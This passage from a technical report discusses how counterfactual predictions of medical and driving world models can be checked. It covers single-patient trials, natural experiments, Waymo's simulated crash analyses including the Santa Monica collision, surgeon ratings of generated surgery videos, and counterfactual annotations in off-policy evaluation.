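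A single-patient trial repeats the comparison many times in one person. For example, a patient alternates between a drug and a placebo for five pairs of periods, with the order in each pair chosen at random. Her blood pressure is lower on the drug by 12, 4, 9, 7 and 8 mmHg. The average reduction is 8 mmHg, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.6, so a model that predicted a reduction of 2 mmHg for her is probably wrong and one that predicted 7 may be right. This tests a prediction about her average response, which no comparison between groups of people can do. It does not show what her blood pressure would have been on the placebo during a particular period when she took the drug.

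Several conditions have to hold:

- The illness is long-lasting and fairly stable.
- The treatment works quickly, and its effect wears off before the next period begins. If a quarter of an 8-point effect remains during the placebo period that follows, the drug appears to lower blood pressure by only 6 points.
- The outcome can happen more than once, which rules out death and permanent cure.
- The patient is willing to keep switching and, ideally, does not know which treatment she is taking.

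Blood pressure drugs, painkillers and some diabetes treatments can meet these conditions, and HealthFormer makes predictions about several of them. Surgery and treatments for sepsis or stroke cannot meet them. Therapy for depression cannot either, because patients cannot unlearn what it taught them. The designs that come closest to testing a counterfactual therefore cannot be used for most of the life-and-death decisions discussed so far.

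### When nobody can run the trial

Some randomized trials would be unethical. Skrifvars and Aneman note that doctors give extra oxygen to almost every patient whose blood oxygen is low, although no randomized trial has shown that it works in these patients. Severe lack of oxygen is so clearly harmful that no hospital could ethically withhold oxygen from such patients at random. Researchers also could not randomly assign the speed at which cars approach real pedestrians.

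Other trials would take too long. During a five-year trial, the developer may replace the model several times, and the treatments may change as well. Emulation can help. Wang and colleagues describe an approach in which analysts first emulate a trial whose results are already known. If their results match the trial's, they apply the same design to people the trial left out, such as pregnant women or patients with several illnesses. Agreement in the first step makes the second more credible, but a confounder that matters only among the new patients could still bias the second result.

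Where no trial exists, developers can look for a comparison that should show no effect. Meijerink and colleagues compared proton therapy with predictions from a model trained on earlier patients treated with photons. They suggest applying the same model to recent patients who still receive photons. These patients' predicted and actual outcomes should match on average, so any gap points to a problem, such as a change in hospital care since the model was trained.

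Natural experiments provide more direct evidence. In a natural experiment, something other than the doctor's judgement of the patient changes who receives a treatment. *Beyond Generative AI* (Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub, 2025) recommends them as a check on what-if predictions from medical world models. Laudy accepts them in place of a trial for checking the average effect predicted by a digital twin.

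Suppose a hospital usually gives a drug to 60% of patients with some illness, and 75% of all the patients survive. During a shortage, only 10% receive the drug and 72% survive. The shortage changed the treatment of 50% of patients and lowered survival by 3 percentage points, so the drug's average effect in those patients is 3/0.5 = 6 points. A model that predicts an effect of 20 points for them is probably wrong. But with 2,000 patients in each period, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so predictions of 2 and 10 points would both fit the data.

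The calculation assumes that the shortage affected survival only through this drug and that the mix of patients stayed the same. If the hospital was also short of nurses that month, the estimate is wrong. The result applies only to patients whose treatment depended on the supply. It leaves out patients who would have received the drug even during the shortage, and they may have been the most seriously ill.

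A hospital can create a natural experiment by accident when it uses a model to decide whom to treat. If it treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, patients at 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly identical but receive different care. Comparing them estimates the treatment's effect near 10% risk, provided that staff do not adjust the scores to get particular patients treated. The comparison can't be used to estimate the effect for patients at 2% or 40%, because the hospital never varies their treatment.

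## Counterfactual simulation of real drives, checked against road data

Researchers cannot randomly assign how fast cars approach children, but a self-driving car records its surroundings in enough detail to rerun a near miss in simulation with one driver behaving differently. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has used such simulations to estimate what its cars would have done if a human had not taken over, and what a human would have done in place of its cars. Its cars have also driven enough miles for researchers to compare simulated safety with actual crash rates.

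### Replaying a drive with one driver changed

The method has five steps:

1. Take a recorded drive, or reconstruct a crash from skid marks, damage and other evidence.
2. Choose a moment shortly before the danger and replace one driver with software or with a model of a human.
3. Simulate that driver's car for the next few seconds.
4. Check whether it overlaps with the recorded position of anyone else. If it does, estimate how the other person would have reacted, and simulate that too.
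5. If the two still collide, estimate the severity from their speeds and the angle of impact.

The recording supplies much of the information needed for abduction, because it shows the road, the weather and everyone's position up to the chosen moment. It can't show how the other road users would have responded if the car had behaved differently. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Waymo car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. Its operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In a simulation without the takeover, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the car behind, still on its recorded path, drives into it, though a real driver would probably have braked.

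The simulation therefore needs a model of how people brake, and a small change in that model can change whether the simulated cars collide. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 18 m apart, and both brake equally hard to a stop. The rear car travels 15 m for every second its driver delays braking after the front car brakes, so the cars collide if the delay is longer than 1.2 seconds.

Injury estimates have thresholds too. Schwall and colleagues expected a front airbag to inflate if the impact changed a vehicle's speed by at least 10 mph. When a car hits a stationary car of the same weight and the two move on together, each changes speed by half the impact speed, so the threshold corresponds to a 20 mph impact. If the simulated brakes are slightly too strong, a 21 mph collision becomes a 19 mph collision and drops into a milder category.

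The starting moment also matters. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, propose a way to decide whether a simulated crash was avoidable. They rewind the simulation by one reaction time, replace the car's planning software with a program trained to avoid collisions, and rerun every vehicle. They don't rewind further because the replacement might then never meet the same situation. But a crash that was unavoidable in the last second may have been easy to avoid five seconds earlier by slowing down.

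### What would have happened without the safety drivers

In 2019, trained operators sat behind the wheel of most Waymo cars around Phoenix, Arizona, and took over when they sensed danger. Counting only the collisions that happened would have made the software look safer than it was. Schwall and colleagues therefore simulated what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. The data covered 6.1 million miles with operators in 2019 and 65,000 miles without them up to September 2020. Waymo (2020) lists such simulations among the methods it uses to judge whether its cars are ready for the road.

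More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. The others, together with the real contacts, made a total of 47.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, between crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into a stationary Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
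| Total | 18 | 29 |

In two of the 29, the car really did collide after the operator took over, and the simulation predicted a worse collision without the takeover. The operators could do little about drivers who hit their cars from behind, but they seem to have prevented nearly all the angled collisions. Eight of the 47 contacts, or one per 770,000 miles, were severe enough to inflate an airbag in at least one vehicle. Five of those eight were simulated, and in all eight another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

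Nobody can check the 29 simulated outcomes directly, because the operators' takeovers changed what happened. Schwall and colleagues calibrated their proprietary models of human reactions with data on real collisions and near-collisions. This is evidence about how people usually react, but not about how the drivers in these 29 cases would have reacted. Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as informative but not definitive, and say later models may give different outcomes.

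The simulated outcome of the head-on collision depends heavily on an assumption about the other driver. Late at night, a car was travelling the wrong way in the Waymo car's lane. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver would have taken no action, because the driving suggested someone badly impaired or tired. If that driver had braked at 7 m/s² starting one second before the impact, the car would have stopped about a metre short.

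The models also gave only one reaction to each situation. Suppose that in each of 100 simulated near misses, a typical driver would have braked in time but one driver in ten would have been too slow. A model of the typical driver would predict no collisions, whereas real drivers would have had about ten. Schwall and colleagues chose single reactions for simplicity and mention that simulations can use a range of reactions instead.

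They simulated each event with the software the car was running at the time. Waymo had since used the same events to improve its software, so testing the newer version on them would have produced misleadingly good results.

Waymo also applied the method to crashes between human drivers. In 2021 it published simulations of 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. When its software replaced the driver who had created the danger, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% and made another 10% less severe. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because software that stops at red lights and never drives drunk doesn't create most of these dangers. The study also included only crashes that people had, so it could not count crashes the software might cause in situations people handle easily.

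### Models of an attentive human driver

Knowing how a good human driver would have responded helps us judge whether a self-driving car responded well. Waymo (2022) introduced NIEON, a reference model of a sober, attentive driver based on two peer-reviewed papers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) uses NIEON as a pass mark, comparing how many collisions and injury-causing collisions it and the software have in the same test scenarios.

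NIEON's response time depends on how long the danger takes to become clear. The researchers fitted a straight line to the response times of drivers who had their eyes on the road when the conflict began. For example, the line might be 0.5 seconds plus 0.7 times the time the danger takes to become clear. If a car ahead braked so hard that the danger was clear within 0.3 seconds, the model would respond after about 0.7 seconds. If a car drifted across the lane marking over 2 seconds, it would respond after 1.9 seconds.

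Changing the constant, here 0.5 seconds, makes the reference driver quicker or slower, much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers. Waymo sets the constant according to how much risk it considers acceptable. The figure for "an attentive human" therefore depends partly on measurement and partly on how demanding Waymo wants the test to be.

Independent tests of other driver models show that realistic behaviour is hard to achieve. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) examined the two models of a competent and careful driver in a United Nations regulation that European authorities use to approve automated vehicles. They found that the models don't properly reflect how urgent a situation is, and they conclude that such models need substantial improvement before regulations rely on them. They want developers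 to test the models on near-crashes for which there are records of what a real driver did.

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) reports an earlier test, which used 3,279 lane changes recorded on busy highways. The researchers trained a published driver model on each lane change and then put it in the same conditions. It crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases, and in the rest it kept unrealistic distances from other cars. This shows that fitting a model to a person's driving doesn't guarantee that the model will drive like that person. The failure doesn't count against NIEON, because this model was meant to help automated cars predict other drivers.

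*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed model from Waymo and Delft University of Technology. The simulated driver expects others to follow the rules of the road and makes a new plan once it has accumulated enough evidence that something is wrong. The model also allows 0.2 seconds for moving a foot between the pedals.

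Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match how people respond when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car crosses the line. They then tested it without further adjustment on a third situation, in which a car pulls out at a junction, and it reproduced many of the human results. That is better evidence than a good fit to the first two situations. But all three involve another vehicle that never reacts to the simulated driver, and these tests don't show how well the model would predict a driver's response to a child running out from behind a car.

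### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and hurried across the street between that vehicle and a large SUV. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

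Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. It said its peer-reviewed model showed that "a fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph, and it presented the difference as a demonstration of its software's safety benefit.

The statement doesn't name the model, though the description fits NIEON. It also gives no response time, braking force or margin of error. Peer reviewers of a model assess the general method, not a calculation made within days of a particular crash.

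We can still use the 14 mph figure to estimate how much later the simulated human braked. Suppose the car and the human both brake at 7 m/s² and reach the girl at the same point on the road. The car must begin braking 3.6 m before that point to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human 1.3 m before it to slow from 17 to 14 mph. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3 m difference in 0.3 seconds, so the claimed advantage amounts to braking about 0.3 seconds sooner. Reporting a single figure hides how sensitive the result is to response time. The impact would have been at 12 mph if the human had responded a tenth of a second sooner, and at 16 mph if a tenth later.

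Such a human would plausibly have hit her too. The girl came from the car's left and was almost past it when its right headlight struck her. A driver who braked 0.3 seconds later would have reached the same point about 0.2 seconds sooner. A child running at 3 m/s would then have been 0.6 m further to the left, still in front of the car. By the same reasoning, a car that arrived a few tenths of a second later might have missed her.

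### Would a careful driver have slowed earlier?

Critics mainly objected to the human driver chosen for the comparison. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have avoided the need for a panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, asked Waymo to release the video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

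Koopman's objection changes the result substantially. The table assumes that the car is the same distance from the girl in each case when she appears, that the driver starts braking one second later, and that the car brakes at 7 m/s².

| Speed before braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at 8 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 1.5 m short |

The driver in all three rows has the same reflexes, so Waymo's claim about reaction speed and Koopman's claim about caution can both be true. The question "What would a human have done?" has no single answer until someone specifies which human, and how long before the danger that human takes over. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* makes a similar distinction between an attentive driver and a "careful and competent" one who adapts to the setting. A study for the UK's Department for Transport reports that consultation and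 research had found no clear definition of "careful and competent".

The speed limit is also in dispute. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 12 m beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. This is possible, but a speed of 17 mph doesn't prove it. A car that left the slower zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently, at 1 m/s², would reach 17 mph in about 6 m, leaving room for 3.6 m of braking. The car's speed record would show whether it had been speeding.

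Newton also writes that the NTSB found the car had not behaved recklessly, but the NTSB's preliminary statement contains no such finding. The statement doesn't give an impact speed or assess the 14 mph figure, and it says the board is still determining the probable cause.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is examining a question closer to Koopman's. It opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency asked Waymo for the 30 seconds of video before the collision and for every relevant analysis and simulation. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders cannot use it to check the calculation. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety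 violations*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in November 2026, mentions the investigation but no outcome.

### Comparing simulated safety with crash rates

Waymo's cars have since driven far more than the 6.1 million miles of the 2020 study. According to company figures for 170 million miles in 2026, reported by The Verge Today, they had 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, 83% fewer that inflated an airbag and 82% fewer with any injury. A later report, Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes.

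The 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on very few crashes. Waymo said its fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week and preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. Together, these figures imply that human drivers would have had about 40 such crashes in 170 million miles and that Waymo's cars had about three. If three is the right count, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 78% and 98%. Even 78% would be a large improvement, provided the human drivers in the comparison faced similar roads and conditions.

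These rates are consistent with the fatal-crash simulations, which predicted that the software would avoid most serious crashes. They do not test the 82% or the 100%, because those percentages describe a fixed set of human crashes, and a crash rate also includes crashes that only the software would have. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and a simulation correctly predicts that the software would avoid 90 of them. If the software also causes 15 crashes of its own over that distance, it has 25 crashes in total, and the observed reduction is 75%.

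Waymo's cars make some mistakes that few human drivers would make, and rerunning old human crashes would not have revealed them. According to Head Topics, one car drove into a flooded part of a road in San Antonio in April 2026 after detecting that the water might be too deep, and others entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks.

The 2020 takeover study is also hard to compare with the recent rates. It used 2019 software on roads around Phoenix with limits up to 45 mph, while the 2026 fleet ran newer software in ten cities. Minor collisions make the comparison harder, because human drivers often don't report them. More than half of the 29 simulated contacts in the 2020 study were in the mildest category, with no injury expected. Waymo publishes the share of its collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, but notes that it has no comparable figure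 for human drivers.

In one case, road data contradicted a claim about how changed software would behave. Waymo said an update it completed in November 2025 had fixed a fault that let its cars pass stopped school buses. NHTSA later found that most of the reported violations happened after the update, and in November 2026 it opened a review of 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

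### What automatic emergency braking could show

Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its driver fails to, allows a cleaner comparison than a robotaxi fleet. Researchers can take recorded crashes, add the braking system in simulation and predict how many it would prevent. They can then check the prediction against the crash rates of otherwise similar cars with and without the system.

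Suppose the simulation predicts that the system would prevent 60 of 100 rear-end crashes, but cars with the system have only 40% fewer. The brakes may be weaker on wet roads than in the simulation, or dirt may sometimes cover the sensors. Some owners may have switched the system off, and others may follow more closely because they trust it. To find the cause, researchers would have to compare predictions and crash rates separately for wet and dry roads, day and night, and different speeds. If they just adjusted the simulation until it predicted a 40% reduction, they could match the total without accounting for the actual cause.

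Confounding could also make an exaggerated prediction look accurate, for example if cautious people are more likely to buy the system.

### Why a correct total does not validate single cases

Even perfect agreement on the total would not confirm the individual predictions. Suppose better braking would have prevented 50 of 100 crashes, and a simulation correctly predicts that total. It could still be wrong about every crash, if the 50 it counted as preventable were the 50 that braking would not have prevented.

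Breaking the total down helps somewhat. If the simulation is also right about the number of crashes prevented on wet roads, at night and at each speed, large errors in one of those groups can't be cancelling out errors in another. Errors can still cancel out within a group, because two crashes may look alike in the data even though one driver was about to brake and the other had fallen asleep.

A 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes is a good reason to expect that Waymo's cars avoid many such crashes, but it is little evidence of whether a particular human driver would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at 14 mph, at 8 mph or not at all. That depends on when she became visible, how the driver approached and how hard the car could brake. The recordings could show some of this, but not how a driver who wasn't there would have approached the school.

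A claim about a single case is strongest when plausible changes to the assumptions don't alter it. If every reaction time from 0.5 to 2 seconds leads to a collision, investigators don't need to know which one is right. They can test a claim by trying a plausible range for each unknown, as Davis did for the eight pedestrian collisions, and by varying the starting moment.

### The Waymo World Model and missing collisions

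The simulations described so far mostly move vehicles according to physics and models of human reactions. A world model can also generate what the car's sensors would have recorded on a path it never took. Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model in 2026. Waymo demonstrated it by simulating a recorded drive along a different route, so Zhang and colleagues cite it as an example of an industrial model with counterfactual claims.

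A demonstration like this can show that the generated scene looks convincing, but not that the events in it would have happened. Zhang and colleagues found that two other driving models often left out an event from the recorded drive when they didn't receive the rest of the recording. That result may not hold for Waymo's model. To test it the same way, Waymo would have to reveal how much of the recording the model uses and compare its output with a simulator in which the true alternative is known. For real drives, Waymo could at least check whether the model reproduces the recorded outcome when the car takes its recorded path.

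*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) applies a check of this kind to recordings of real accidents. Most training data come from drives that ended safely, partly because drivers and safety operators resolve dangerous situations before they become crashes. The data therefore include many near-collisions but hardly any collisions. The researchers started the models about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before the collision in each of 100 accidents involving the car with the camera. The models received one image and the car's path, but no information about how anyone else would move. Vista and another model, GEM, often generated a future without the collision.

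The researchers then trained a new model on a roughly even mix of ordinary driving and accident footage, weighting errors more heavily in the areas around other road users. This model predicted the collisions more faithfully. Because training on so many accidents might lead it to predict collisions that didn't happen, they also tested it on 150 clips without a collision, 50 of them from the same source as the accident footage. They report a low rate of false collisions.

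They also tested the model on 200 difficult scenes, each with two proposed paths of which only one succeeded, so guessing would be right half the time. The model chose the successful path more reliably than Vista did. In further tests, a research van approached a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, and the model's ability to choose between paths carried over to this new footage without further training.

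A bias towards safe endings is especially harmful in counterfactual simulation, because a model that generates a safe ending whatever the car does will make a takeover look unnecessary or a faster approach look harmless. The accident test can expose this bias because the recording shows that the collision happened. The test cannot confirm predictions for a path the car did not take. Even the improved model starts from a single image, so its predictions are interventional, like Vista's direct predictions.

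## What review by domain experts can establish

Trials and crash rates test averages and totals, so developers who want to check individual predictions often turn to experts such as surgeons, intensive-care doctors and crash investigators. Developers may give these reviewers any of four tasks, and the answers deserve more trust for some tasks than for others.

| Task | Example of an answer | How someone else could check it |
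|---|---|---|
| Name confounders and realistic actions | "We start this drug earlier in patients who look exhausted" | Look for the pattern in the records, or start recording the factor |
| Spot impossible outputs | "Nobody with that blood pressure would be awake" | Compare the output with established physiology or physics |
| Rate plausibility | "This looks like a real operation" | Mix in real cases and see whether they score higher |
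| State what would have happened | "She would have lived on the other drug" | Usually impossible for that patient |

Experts are most useful for spotting what an analysis has left out. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data made sense only to someone who knew how hospitals treated asthmatic patients. Doctors can also tell an analyst which ventilator settings staff change together, or whether "the drug" in the records covers doses with different effects. But experts can't certify that an analysis includes every confounder, because even a long list may be incomplete.

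The second task can falsify a model. One truly impossible output shows that the model is wrong, and experts can recognize it without knowing the missing outcome. Finding nothing strange is much weaker evidence. In both the mild and drastic models of the trial in which 60% survived with treatment and 50% without, each simulated patient lives or dies under each option, as real patients do. A doctor could read every simulated case from both models without finding a fault, although the models disagree about whether most of the treated patients who survived would have died without the treatment.

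### Surgeons' ratings of generated operations

Plausibility ratings have become common for models that generate video of surgery. Surgeons can notice when a video shows something clinically nonsensical. According to the survey *Surgical Video Generation From Diffusion to World Models* (2026), the usual automatic scores can miss such errors because they measure how a video looks.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?*, tested Veo-3, Google's general video generator, without further training it on surgery. They took 50 clips from recordings of three hysterectomies and three pituitary gland operations. Veo-3 received one frame from just before each clip and a text prompt naming the procedure, and generated the next eight seconds. Two laparoscopic surgeons rated the hysterectomy videos and two neurosurgeons rated the pituitary ones, scoring each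 video at one, three and eight seconds on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (indistinguishable from reality).

| What the surgeons rated | Hysterectomy, 1 second | Hysterectomy, 8 seconds | Pituitary, 1 second | Pituitary, 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the scene | 3.72 | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.41 |
| Handling of instruments | 3.36 | 1.78 | 2.77 | 1.75 |
| Response of the tissue | 3.06 | 1.64 | 2.84 | 1.78 |
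| Surgical purpose | 3.11 | 1.61 | 2.03 | 1.13 |

Veo-3's videos continued to look convincing even when they showed the surgery incorrectly. Image faults made up only 6.2% of the errors the surgeons listed for the hysterectomies and 2.8% for the pituitary operations. Giving Veo-3 the stage the operation had reached made no consistent difference.

There are two kinds of error, though, and only one clearly counts against the model. In one video, a suction tool drags away a whole block of gel foam as if the block were stuck to it, when it should have removed only the loose fluid and debris. No choice by the surgeon could produce that result. In another, the real surgeon injected glue onto the membrane around the brain, while the generated surgeon wiped it with a cotton pad. A single frame and the name of the procedure may not be enough to predict which action comes next. The raters had watched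 the real continuation first, so their scores for purpose partly measure whether Veo-3 guessed what this surgeon did. The scores for tissue response matter more for counterfactual use, because the user would supply the action and the model would have to predict its consequence.

Later models trained for surgery show the same order of scores, with smaller gaps. In *Hierarchical Curriculum Learning for Surgical Video Generation* (2026), six clinicians gave generated thyroid operations 4.33 for image quality, 3.50 for anatomy and 3.33 for clinical reliability. They disagreed more about anatomy and reliability than about image quality. *SurgTransfer* (2026) describes a model that transfers an action from one surgical scene to another. Five surgeons rated forty videos, and their scores again fell as the questions moved from appearance towards purpose. On purpose, the model scored 3.23 and an older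 model scored 2.62.

The average of several surgeons' ratings can be much more reliable than one surgeon's rating. In *Beyond Masks and Trajectories* (2026), four surgeons independently rated 90 videos from nine versions of the paper's models, in shuffled order and without knowing which version had made each video. Their average rating of whether the right instrument did the right thing to the right tissue had a reliability of 0.74 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. From these figures, the standard formula for averaging raters gives a reliability of only 0.42 to 0.54 for a single surgeon.

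How much reviewers agree also depends on what they are asked. *REMEDY* (2026), a benchmark of generated videos for medical teaching, reports that human raters agreed on whether each of 450 videos was a strict clinical success but differed in their graded scores for clinical quality. Raters can agree more easily on a strict pass or fail, especially if most videos fail.

None of these ratings tests a counterfactual prediction, even when the raters agree. A high score means that the events shown could happen in such an operation. Suppose a surgeon nicked an artery and the patient bled, and a model generates a video in which a slower cut causes no bleeding. Surgeons may well find that video realistic, but they may find one in which the slower cut also causes bleeding just as realistic. At most one of the two shows what would have happened to this patient. Fan and colleagues warn that better generation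 makes it easier to produce plausible-looking but clinically invalid courses of illness, so a good rating may become weaker evidence as the images improve.

### Agreement with what doctors did

Some developers check whether a model would choose the treatment that the doctor chose, which draws on expert judgment without asking experts for a review. PatientWM, the intensive-care world model described earlier, was tested this way on 13,143 decisions at which the doctor had given or changed a treatment. For each decision, the model received a short list of possible treatments, predicted the patient's course under each, and ranked them by how ill it expected the patient to be. Where the doctor's choice was on the list, PatientWM ranked it first 75% of the time and first or second 91% of the time. The best competing model scored 69% and 91%.

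*PatientWM* states in its appendix that the score is a stand-in for clinicians' behaviour and does not show that a treatment was best or that a counterfactual prediction was correct.

A model can agree with doctors more often than another model does and still give worse advice. Suppose doctors pick the better of two drugs for 80 of every 100 patients. A model that always picks the better drug would agree with them on 80 patients, while one that copies them would agree on all 100, including the 20 they got wrong. The copying model may also be unable to predict what either drug does.

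The design of the test weakens the evidence further. The list included only treatments from the same patient's earlier record, plus the option of no update, and it covered about 56% of the treatment items that doctors gave. The 75% therefore leaves out many of the decisions where the doctor tried something new. The scoring formula also counts ties as agreement, so a model that gave every option the same score would reach 100% agreement with the doctors.

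Low agreement with experts can still be a useful warning. If a model would withhold vasopressors from most patients with very low blood pressure, reviewers should find out why before anyone acts on its recommendations. The model may be wrong, or occasionally it may have found something clinicians missed, and reviewers can't tell which from the agreement score.

### Asking clinicians for the missing outcome

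A more ambitious approach uses experts' answers as data. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, propose showing clinicians a recorded case and asking what they think would have happened under a different treatment. The answer, called a counterfactual annotation, is then used in the off-policy evaluation of a new treatment rule. This is especially appealing when doctors rarely chose the treatment that the new rule recommends.

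Adding the annotations to the records as extra patients gives wrong results, even if every annotation is right. Suppose half of all patients are mild cases who always survive and half are severe cases who always die, whichever treatment they receive, so survival is 50% under any treatment rule. A hospital has one record of each kind, both on treatment A, and a clinician correctly states that the mild patient would also have survived on B. Adding this annotation as a third patient raises the estimated survival rate to two out of three, because the mild patient is counted twice.

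Tang and Wiens avoid this by splitting each patient's weight between the recorded outcome and the annotations, so that every patient still counts once. In the simplest version, clinicians annotate every treatment the patient did not receive, and each patient contributes:

π_new(a | s) × r + Σ π_new(ã | s) × g(ã)

Here s is the patient's condition, a is the treatment given, and r is its recorded outcome. Each ã is another treatment, g(ã) is the clinician's answer for it, and π_new is the probability that the new rule would choose a treatment. If the new rule never chooses the treatment the doctor gave, the recorded outcomes get zero weight and the estimate is only an average of clinicians' opinions.

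In a hypothetical group of 100 similar patients, 80 received treatment A and 20 received B. Ten of the 20 patients on B survived, and the true survival rate on B is 50% for everyone. The new rule would give B to all 100. The clinicians annotating the 80 patients who received A are too optimistic about B and judge that 48 of them (60%) would have survived on it. The estimated survival rate under the new rule is then (10 + 48)/100 = 58%, 8 points too high.

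Tang and Wiens show that, in general, with equal weights, the bias is the clinicians' average error for each treatment, multiplied by the share of similar patients who did not receive that treatment and by the probability that the new rule would choose it. Here that is 10 points × 80% × 100% = 8 points. Collecting data from more patients would not reduce this bias. If nobody had received B, the bias would be the full 10 points, so clinicians' errors matter most for treatments that few similar patients received.

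The question is harder for sequences of treatments, because the clinician has to predict the patient's whole future after one different decision, assuming that every later decision follows the new rule. Tang and Wiens admit that such answers may be impossible to obtain, and expect clinicians to assume usual care after that decision instead. They suggest using the records to estimate how much the expected outcome differs between the two assumptions, then adjusting the clinicians' answers by that amount.

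They tested the method on 50 datasets, each with 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. The true value of every treatment rule was known, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Annotations | Typical error | Correct on whether the new rule beats the old |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 76.5% |
| Perfect, added as extra patients | 0.128 | 50.0% |
| Perfect, with split weights | 0.013 | 95.7% |
| Assuming usual care afterwards | 0.070 | 86.8% |
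| Assuming usual care, then corrected | 0.028 | 90.1% |

Even large random errors in the annotations did little harm, because they mostly cancelled out over many patients. Averaging does not remove the error that arises when annotators share a tendency to be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

A program generated all these annotations from the simulator's answers, and no clinician took part. The experiment therefore shows how useful good annotations would be, but not whether doctors can supply them. Tang and Wiens say studies with real annotators are needed to find out. The workload is also a problem. With 25 possible dose combinations, each four-hour period has 24 alternatives to the one given, so annotating them all for 1,000 patients with 13 periods each would take 24 × 1,000 × 13 = 312,000 answers.

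### When the annotations are wrong

In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) assume that experts will probably make systematic errors, such as overrating an uncommon treatment. They found that imperfect annotations can make an estimate worse than using none, and they looked for a safer way to use them.

Mandyam and colleagues start with the doubly robust estimate, which uses recorded outcomes to correct a model's predictions. An analyst can use experts' annotations to train the model, to calculate the correction, or for both. They prove that using annotations only to train the model leaves the estimate unbiased even when the annotations are biased, provided that doctors sometimes chose every treatment the new rule would choose and that the analyst knows how often. Using annotations in the correction, whether or not they also help train the model, passes the annotators' bias on to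 the estimate.

In the earlier example, a model trained on the 20 recorded outcomes and the 80 optimistic annotations predicts 58% survival on B. Of the 20 patients who received B, 50% survived, which is 8 points lower than predicted. The correction subtracts those 8 points from every patient's prediction, which brings the estimate back to 50%.

This protection disappears if nobody received B, because there is then no gap to measure. Annotations used this way can stabilize an estimate when real outcomes are scarce, but they can't safely replace real outcomes when there are none, even though that situation is what made them attractive.

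The team tested the estimators on data from hospital patients who received potassium through a drip. They used patients without kidney disease to estimate how often the doses given to kidney patients would bring potassium into the normal range, then compared the estimate with the kidney patients' actual results. With 100 annotations, the version that used them only to train the model had the smallest error, and the 2023 method, which relies on the annotations directly, had the largest. The annotations came from o1, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, and again not from clinicians.

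*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) went further and proposed language models as the regular source of annotations, because clinicians' time is expensive. Five models were each given a patient's details, advice from a medical reference work on what matters for the prediction, and a dose of potassium or sodium that the patient had not received. The models predicted the blood level three hours after the drip ended, and a formula scored how close that level was to normal.

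As a basic check, the team asked the models to predict the result of the dose each patient did receive. The team scored them from 0 to 1 on how well they placed the result below, within or above the normal range. The models scored 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium. This check gives little evidence of how well they predict the result of a dose the patient did not receive.

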